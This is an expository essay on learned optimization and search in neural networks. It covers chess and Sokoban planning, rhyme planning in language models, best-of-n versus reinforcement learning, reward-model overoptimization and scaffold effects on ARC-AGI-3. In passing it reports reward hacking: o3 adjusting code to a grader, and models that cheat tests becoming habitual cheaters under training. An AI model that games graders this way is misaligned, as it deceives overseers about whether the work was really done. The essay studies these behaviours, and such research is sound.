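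A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same filters. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Patching and probing showed that the look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution.

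The forgotten puzzles show that the policy does not reliably choose moves by the network's own estimate of who will win. That estimate comes from a second output, the value head. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. The training targets did not favor the safe move either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces those targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. Leela's look-ahead affects which move it plays, and so steers the game, but none of these studies identifies an objective by which the policy ranks moves.

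### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the network no model of the game to plan with. The network updates its internal state three times before every move, and it solved more levels when it got extra time to compute before moving. This looked like planning, but a complicated set of habits might have produced the same effect.

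In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that such a network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They used probes to predict, from the activations at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and in some levels the network replaced a short route that couldn't work with a longer one. Over 15 extra rounds of computation before the first move, the decoded plans became more accurate predictions of the agent's later moves.

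Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short path, which it takes by default, or a long one. They added the vector for "never step here" along the short path and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long path 90–99% of the time, compared with 28–34% with random vectors. In similar levels, where the choice was between two routes for a box, the rate was 56–81%, compared with 4–32% with random vectors.

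So the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a plan improves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that one of their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. But they found no representation of a plan's value and no sign that the network holds several plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

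*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, revised this. The researchers read the plan directly from the network's channels, each of which holds one number for every square. If a "down" channel is active at some square, a box there will move down. Erasing the stored contents of 59 such channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. The weights between these channels extend a route square by square. Walls add negative activation, which the same weights carry back along the route, removing the steps that led to the wall. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only one is active. When the researchers deleted the suppressing weights, both routes remained.

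On this account, the network has everything a search requires. The competing routes are the options, the strength of their activation evaluates them, and their mutual suppression selects among them. The same numbers would then represent both the plan and how good it is, which may explain why the earlier work found no separate value. The 2025 paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers, trained networks that search for actions using an objective of their own, now exist.

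It also reports a small difference between what the network learned and what the reward favors. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route gets more reward, but the activations contain no record of a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

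The network's planning does decide where the boxes go in Sokoban, but the word "objective" fits only loosely, because activation spreads out from the target squares and no component scores finished plans against a stated goal. The game also suits the network unusually well, since the network's internal state is laid out like the board and can represent a route directly. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

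### Rhymes and the next word

Pretraining scores a language model only on predicting the next piece of text. A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether the model prepares for later text, because the words of the second line have to lead to a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that tend to stand for something recognizable, such as a particular word. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for candidate rhyme words were already active. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for another word, the line ended differently. This intervention worked only at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

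This shows that the model can choose a later word in advance, but not whether it chooses the words in between to lead up to that word. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if one internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier text that leads up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a", and some models have a feature for "accountant" that causes them to write "an". When writing couplets, models often identify the rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

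*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests this in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Steering at the end of the first line made the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, switch to a new rhyme. The experimenters then removed the steering and gave the model the middle of the line it had written under steering. If the model had chosen those words to lead to the new rhyme, they should still have led to it. Instead, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the test used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, but it suggests that the planned rhyme has little influence on the words leading up to it.

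Studies that looked for the same planning in other models disagree. *What's the plan?* (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in all of them. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones. But when they patched those activations, only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, depended on them. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested Anthropic's result on open models, interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. That study looked for features that write rhyme words, so it could have missed a plan stored in some other form.

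The disagreement probably comes partly from the methods. Steering adds a strong signal and shows that later computation can respond to it, while patching replaces the model's own activations and shows whether the model was relying on them. A model might follow a plan that an experimenter inserts at the line break without ever making one there itself. Ma and Rui also found that most of their models contained information about the rhyme in a place where they didn't use it, so a probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's output.

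When a language model plans a rhyme, the objective it represents is a word or a sound, and the plan controls the rest of one line. The candidate words in Haiku look like options, but the experiments don't show the model scoring them and choosing the best. We can't infer from this whether o3 silently weighed its options when it adjusted its code to a grader, because that would involve comparing the grader's likely reactions to different programs.

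### Gradient descent inside a prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. According to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, a transformer can do this by running gradient descent, the algorithm used to train it, on those examples.

Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. A learner could fit the rule y = wx to the examples by gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors. It starts with w = 0, where the slope is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3. The remaining errors are now 1 and 2, so the slope is −(1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = −5. The next step takes w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Further steps bring the prediction closer to 6.

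The first prediction can also be written as

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

Each example's answer, 2 or 4, is weighted by the product of the example's input and the new input. Attention works similarly. It compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up their contents, weighted by how well they match. A simplified attention layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can carry out several if each layer also replaces the examples' answers with the remaining errors. The number w never appears among the network's weights and exists only in the effect of these sums on the prediction.

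If a transformer does this, it contains an optimizer whose objective is to fit the examples in the prompt. A 2023 sequel by von Oswald and colleagues drew this conclusion and called the process mesa-optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. Their objection is sound, but it is about how the optimizer behaves and doesn't show that the transformer lacks one. In Skalse's terms, such a transformer is like the linear-programming solver, because it solves an optimization problem, computes a prediction and stops without pushing its environment in any direction.

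Another difficulty is that several algorithms can give similar answers. The sum above can also be described as a weighted vote among the examples, with no mention of learning. An exact solver would have answered 6 immediately, while gradient descent would have answered 3 after one step, so researchers can tell these two apart by comparing a network's intermediate predictions with each. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so a model whose answer changes when someone reorders them must be doing something else or something more. Jenner and colleagues also note that work on learned optimization has focused on simple domains and on models that researchers trained for the purpose, so it is far removed from commercial language models.

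Designers can also build in an optimizer deliberately. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a network that models text by "locally optimal test-time training", fitting part of itself to the text as it reads. In one comparison, it averaged 40.6 over four benchmarks, against 42.2 for a standard transformer. Researchers don't need probes to infer that such a network contains an optimizer. Its designers also chose the objective it uses while reading, so that particular objective can't have emerged unexpectedly from training.

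### A proof that reinforcement learning can teach search

The work on chess and Sokoban examined networks after training. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues prove that training produces a search procedure in a simplified setting.

Their agent starts at the root of a tree that it can't see. Each internal node has k children, and one of the leaves, which have none, is the goal. At each step, the agent learns which node it has reached and whether that node is internal, a failed leaf or the goal. It can go down to any child or back up to the parent. If it repeats an action at the same node or tries an impossible one, the episode ends. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

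Yang and colleagues construct a small transformer with two attention heads that solves this task by depth-first search, which means following one branch to its end before backing up to try another. One head tracks which children of the current node the agent has already tried. The other detects failure and makes the agent go back up. They then prove that policy-gradient training can produce this mechanism without any examples of good searching. The agent trains first on trees of depth 1, where it learns to leave a failed leaf and not to repeat itself. On trees of depth 2, it also learns to leave an internal node once it has tried all the children. The resulting policy succeeds on deeper trees than those used in training.

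The proof covers a much simplified setting, in which most of the attention parameters are fixed at zero, the environment labels every dead end, and the trees come in order of depth. It shows that rewards given only at the end can be enough to teach search, but not that they are enough in a large language model, which has to recognize dead ends without labels.

This search also differs from the one in the Sokoban network. The agent's options are places in its surroundings, and it finds out whether a branch is any good by going down it, since it can always come back. At each step, the network only excludes the children it has tried and picks one of the rest at random. If the goal is more likely to be in some branches than in others, and the reward is discounted for delay, training produces a policy that tries the likelier branches first, but this ranking is still a habit stored in the weights.

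In the constructed network, the weights that would respond to the goal label are all zero. They never need to respond, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent and tree together reliably end up at the goal, and training selected the network for getting there, but the network contains no representation of the goal to compare anything with.

### Harm without an inner search

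Demski thought that a network with no internal search could still steer toward a bad outcome, and the researcher Matthew Barnett describes how this might happen in *Malign generalization without internal search*. He imagines an agent trained to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red. The agent might learn several rules of thumb for different situations and a simple switch that selects among them. One rule might fire the thrusters according to the position of the red ground. If a later pad is blue and there is a patch of red rock nearby, the agent will land competently on the rock. The agent does not compare possible landings, and no internal objective has gone wrong. It still flies well, but its rules no longer serve the purpose they were selected for.

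In a discussion headed *Computing the fastest route to Paris doesn't involve search?*, one commenter defends the lander example as a counterexample to the view that such failures happen only when an internal search has the wrong target. Someone could still describe the lander as searching for red ground, but the commenter calls that an unnatural way to rationalize its behaviour. A reader of Barnett's post compared the lander to ants in a death spiral, which follow one another in a circle. The reader thought that a pattern of behaviour spread over many ants could produce the spiral without any ant searching for anything.

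A network could also combine rules and search, for example by switching among rules of thumb that contain searches. Leela already combines the two, since its look-ahead and its preference for safe play both influence the move, and sometimes the preference outweighs the look-ahead. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would predict a sacrifice on the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually plays a quiet move.

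## How much comes from search at inference time?

Leela Chess Zero plays better with its usual tree search than with its network alone, although the search doesn't change any of the weights. The program's strength therefore comes partly from training and partly from computation during the game. Researchers have measured how much each adds in a few systems.

### Solving each problem or learning from many

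Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, explains the difference between direct and amortized optimization with a problem from statistics, in which someone estimates a hidden quantity θ from an observation x. For example, x could be the brightness and colour of a star, and θ its distance. A direct optimizer works on one star at a time:

θ*(direct) = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Here p is a model of how distances and observations are related, and q is the current guess. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of q's probability to p's. "Argmin" means the value that minimizes the expression. The optimizer has to start again for each new star.

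An amortized optimizer does its work in advance, on a whole dataset D of observations with known solutions θ*:

φ*(amortized) = argmin over φ of E[L(θ*, f(x; φ))]

E is the average over the dataset, f is a function such as a neural network, φ is its weights, and the loss L measures how far the function's estimate is from the known solution. Once the weights are set, estimating the distance of a new star takes one pass through the network. Tree search and other planning programs are direct optimizers. Image classifiers, language models and agents from model-free reinforcement learning are mostly amortized.

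Millidge argues that planners and learned functions fail differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a planner can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do, and its safety depends mainly on its objective. A learned function's behaviour depends on how its training generalizes, and Millidge expects it to stay fairly close to what the function did before. If the training data make dangerous behaviour very improbable, fitting the data better should make the function safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. To illustrate the limits of such a function, he imagines asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. The training text contains no such book, so a better model would only imitate more accurately what people today would guess.

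Millidge thought that a network of fixed depth, which runs a set number of layers and cannot loop or branch, would have difficulty containing a powerful search. One reader replied that nobody knows what direct optimization requires, and that people assume it needs iteration because they are thinking of searches over graphs. Leela's network has a fixed depth and still looks ahead, which gives this reply some support but does not establish that the network searches. Millidge also allowed that a search could extend over many passes, with the network writing text that its later passes read.

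Another reader argued that modelling a distribution isn't safe in itself, because any behaviour can be described as a distribution. If we had a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligent system should behave, we could make a system safe by training it to imitate that data, but nobody has such a dataset. This seems right to me, but it doesn't refute Millidge's narrower point that people can inspect a dataset before training but can't list in advance what a strong planner will find.

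The summary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. In the discussion below it, one reader could hardly tell a direct optimizer from a mesa-optimizer. The terms overlap, but people can also write a direct optimizer by hand. Another reader pointed out that a system can learn a direct optimization algorithm from data.

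The summary also notes that each kind can improve the other. A planner can start from the moves a learned policy suggests and use learned evaluations to cut off unpromising branches. Its results can then serve as better training data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, did both.

### Go with and without the search

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program also runs Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at each step, follows the move with the highest sum of an average evaluation and a bonus. The average covers the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the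 number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly and turns to others as the bonus shrinks. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports the strength of the trained network with and without this search. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, and the program with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search, though nobody has played enough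 games to check. The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors.

It would be wrong to conclude that training supplied 3,055 points and search the other 2,130. The search depends on the network for its candidate moves and its evaluations, and the network owes its strength to earlier searches. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, so that, as DeepMind (2017) put it, the program became its own teacher. In every position of every training game, it ran a search, which usually found better moves than the network did alone. Training then changed the network to reduce the loss

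l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second, a sum over moves, pulls the network's probabilities p toward the search's probabilities π. The third discourages large weights.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.20, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it, so π is 0.75. One training step raises the network's score for that move in proportion to 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The next search starts from the improved network and finds still better moves, which become the next training targets. Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator. The search optimizes directly during each game, and training stores the results in the weights, where a single pass through the network can use them.

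Go is close to an ideal case for search because its rules are exact, chance plays no part, and the program can often judge a position without playing the game to its end. Millidge notes that planning far ahead is much harder when predictions are uncertain, because small forecasting errors grow quickly. Most control systems that plan ahead replan at every step, using their latest observations.

### Search around a language model, and search written by one

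*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a transformer with 2.7 billion weights. The researchers trained the model only on text about board games, labelled with evaluations from strong game engines. It can work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each.

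In external planning, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to evaluate positions. The model also keeps track of the board, so the search needs no chess software. The researchers estimated these ratings for chess:

| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Tree search with random playouts, 100 simulations, no model | 805 |
| Model alone | 2,923 |
| Model with 100 simulations | 2,988 |
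| Model with 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| Model with 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |

A hundred simulations thus add 65 points to the model's rating, while adding the model to a plain search of the same size raises the rating by more than 2,000 points. In Connect Four, a much simpler game, search accounts for more of the gain. On a scale where the plain search scores 0, the model alone scores 98 and the model with 100 simulations scores 342. How much search adds depends on the game and on how good the network already is. The chess ratings also ignore thinking time, and Schultz and colleagues warn that the versions with search would be too slow for the fast games that the engines' ratings refer to.

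In internal planning, the model does the search itself by writing it out as text. Schultz and colleagues finetuned the model on search trees written as text, with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. Given a position and a tree size, the model writes down candidate moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions, carries the evaluations back to the starting position and chooses a move, all in one call. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the tree had the requested shape 99.6% of the time. Playing strength rose with the length of the text. In one example, the model at first rated the wrong move highest, then explored three lines one step further and found the only winning move.

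The swap test described earlier would give different results for the two designs. Removing the outside program stops the external search and leaves a player rated 2,923. The internal search has no outside program to remove, because the model learned the procedure in training and carries it out by writing. The model's weights hold a general search method, and the options and evaluations for a given position exist only in the text. This is a clear case of a learned function performing direct optimization, as one of Millidge's readers had suggested was possible. But the game engines provided an accurate evaluation of every position, and Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation is still an open question.

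### How far can training replace longer reasoning?

Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also write at length before they answer, though usually without a search tree of a fixed shape. Developers can improve their results with more reinforcement learning or with more computation for each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate how the two compare. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference computation typically takes 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning.

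Ord's online post *How well does RL scale* reports that OpenAI's models went from about 26% to 88% on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, as the computation for reinforcement learning grew by a factor of 10,000 across the training of o1 and o3. Ord argues that companies could afford such increases only because they started with very little computation for reinforcement learning, and that most further gains will need longer reasoning, which makes every answer cost more.

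Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. The thin data are a good reason not to rely on the exact exchange rate, which is based largely on curves from one company's models. The rate also doesn't make the two kinds of computation interchangeable. As Epoch AI describes Ord's argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. A model without that training might benefit little from room for 100 times more text.

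Inference computation can also be used for training, as it was in AlphaGo Zero. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for regulation depend heavily on whether companies use the extra computation to serve customers or in internal training. Search used only to answer one customer's question has to be repeated for the next customer, but training on data produced by search can improve every later answer.

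### The best of sixteen answers

Training and search at inference time are easiest to compare when both optimize the same score. Suppose a developer has a language model and a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. She can use the reward model's scores to update the language model's weights by reinforcement learning, or she can leave the weights alone, draw n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

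A common way to measure how far either method moves the model's behaviour is the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the old one. For best-of-n, we can work it out directly. Rank all the answers the base model might give by their scores, and let u be the fraction of its answers that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n draws makes an answer at rank u more probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, which is log n + (n − 1)E[log u]. For the winning answer, the average of log u is −1/n, so

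KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is about 2.6 bits, less than the 4 bits one might expect from choosing one answer in sixteen, because the best of sixteen draws lands in the top sixteenth of the model's answers only about 64% of the time. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching only 5.9 nats at a thousand draws.

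Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice, as with long texts that receive finely graded scores. A coding agent whose repairs simply pass or fail is closer to the counterexample. If half its repairs pass and the scaffold picks any one that does, the best of sixteen differs from its ordinary output by about 0.69 nats, not the 1.84 the formula gives.

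### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so pushing its score up far enough can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, optimized a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

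R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and larger proxies had smaller β. Both curves rise and then fall.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. Drawing sixteen answers gives d = 1.35 and a gain of about 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 when d is 2, which takes about 148 draws, and falls back to zero when d is 4, which would take about 24 million. These values are only illustrative, but they show why it takes so many samples to do serious damage by best-of-n. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The curve for reinforcement learning also declines more gently, returning to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

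Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They explain the two coefficients by different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise of the same size. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better, because noise accounts for the other point. This kind of error shrinks the gain and affects α, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers might usually be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when more length no longer helps.

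Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Training can change a model's style in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

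Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion weights. The larger one started out better and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. They thought that neither model could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Later models adjust their work to what they believe a grader rewards, so extrapolating the 2022 curves to them would be risky.

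### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning curve on methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve still fitted, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, so its form doesn't depend on training against an explicit reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

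Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data led to better results, but no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a developer learns about quality from M comparisons between pairs of answers. Only a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the new policy diverges from the old one by at most K nats, its average gain in quality is at most

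σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K follows from a general inequality, under which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K). For best-of-16, where K is at most 1.84, the limit is 1.92σ. If the scores were perfect, the best of sixteen answers would on average be 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-n comes close to the limit for its divergence. The part with M arises because a developer can do no better than average among answers that appear in no comparison, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers.

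According to this bound, the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, so the number of answers worth drawing grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. Drawing more than that mostly selects for the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the preference labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better than log M. The experiments strongly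 support slowly diminishing returns to data and give weaker support to the exact formula.

They obtained the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting gives the policy that reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty would ideally reach. The researchers calculated this policy by reweighting the base model's answers, without training a language model, and list policy training as future work. The result therefore shows that selection and reinforcement learning have similar ideal outcomes, but an actual training run may reach a different one.

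### What stays in the weights

Training and selection at inference time can thus produce similar answers, but they use compute at different times. Best-of-16 generates sixteen answers every time someone asks a question. If a training run uses as much compute as generating 15 million answers, and gives the same improvement with one answer per question, it uses less compute in total after a million questions. Selection also needs a grader for every question. A coding agent can keep the best of sixteen repairs only if the customer's program has tests, whereas a trained agent can also make better repairs to programs without tests.

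If a base model writes a program that cheats the tests once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 sampling can raise that rate to at most 0.16%, because it only chooses among 16 of the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If cheating reliably earns more reward than honest work, a long enough training run can make it the model's usual response. The model can then cheat on other tasks, even after the developer has removed the grader.

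The limit applies to selection among complete answers, not to inference-time search in general. If a scaffold picks the best of sixteen options at each of an agent's forty commands, a particular sequence of commands can become up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, times more likely, which is effectively no limit. Such a search can reach behaviour that the base model would almost never produce, as Millidge feared of direct optimizers, even though the weights are unchanged.

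The two methods also differ in how a developer can correct a mistake. If she fixes a faulty test, the next selection will use the corrected version. With reinforcement learning, the model keeps whatever the old test taught it until further training changes it. Selection loses this advantage if she uses the selected answers as training data. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 finetuned their model on best-of-n answers. As with AlphaGo Zero, such training puts the results of a search into the weights, along with any errors in the scores.

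## What do the scaffold and the organization add?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out each game's rules and goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played the games inside two different scaffolds. Its best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Since the model was the same each time, the extra points depended on the software around it.

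### One model in two scaffolds

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It gives the model all the information it needs to play, but the model's earlier reasoning carries over only if the model writes it in its visible notes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This scaffold carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

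OpenAI had explained why this matters two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold then threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh on each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

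ARC Prize tested Astra in both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 points at high. The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about three in the adapter. Although scores near 100% have little room to rise, someone who tested Astra only in the adapter would think that extra reasoning hardly helps with these games.

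The adapter preserves reasoning that the model produced. It contains nothing about the games, proposes no moves and compares no options. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and with summaries of long conversations, so part of the gain comes from training rather than the scaffold. The Standard harness keeps the model from using that training.

Subtraction also gives different answers depending on whether we change the model or the scaffold first, and neither order is more correct. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different scaffolds. Of the 92 points between them, moving from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 55, and then moving Astra to the adapter accounts for 37. If we change the scaffold first, its share is whatever Sol gains from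 the change. Sol gained 25 points on the public games, but the 7.8% comes from different games.

The division is even less clear when the model writes its own scaffold. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. In other games, it wrote search algorithms and planners. The harness supplied only a place to run code, and programs that the trained model had written minutes before did the search at inference time. ARC Prize says such results measure the model and its tools together.

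### Varying the model and the scaffold separately

One way to go beyond a single comparison is to run several models in several scaffolds and split the variation in their scores. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which does this for medical tasks, writes a score as

score = μ + α(model) + β(scaffold) + γ(model, scaffold) + ε

μ is the average of all scores, α is how far a model's average is above or below μ, and β is the same for a scaffold. The interaction, γ, is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular scaffold than μ + α + β, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

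Suppose coding model A repairs 70% of bugs in scaffold X and 50% in scaffold Y, while model B repairs 50% in X and 70% in Y. Both models average 60%, and so do both scaffolds, so α and β are zero and all of the variation comes from the interaction between model and scaffold. *MedicalHarness* defines the harness share as the part of the variation due to the scaffold plus the interaction, which is 100% here. A "model share" defined the same way would also be 100%. Although the two scaffolds perform equally well on average, a developer who already has model A gains 20 percentage points by choosing X over Y.

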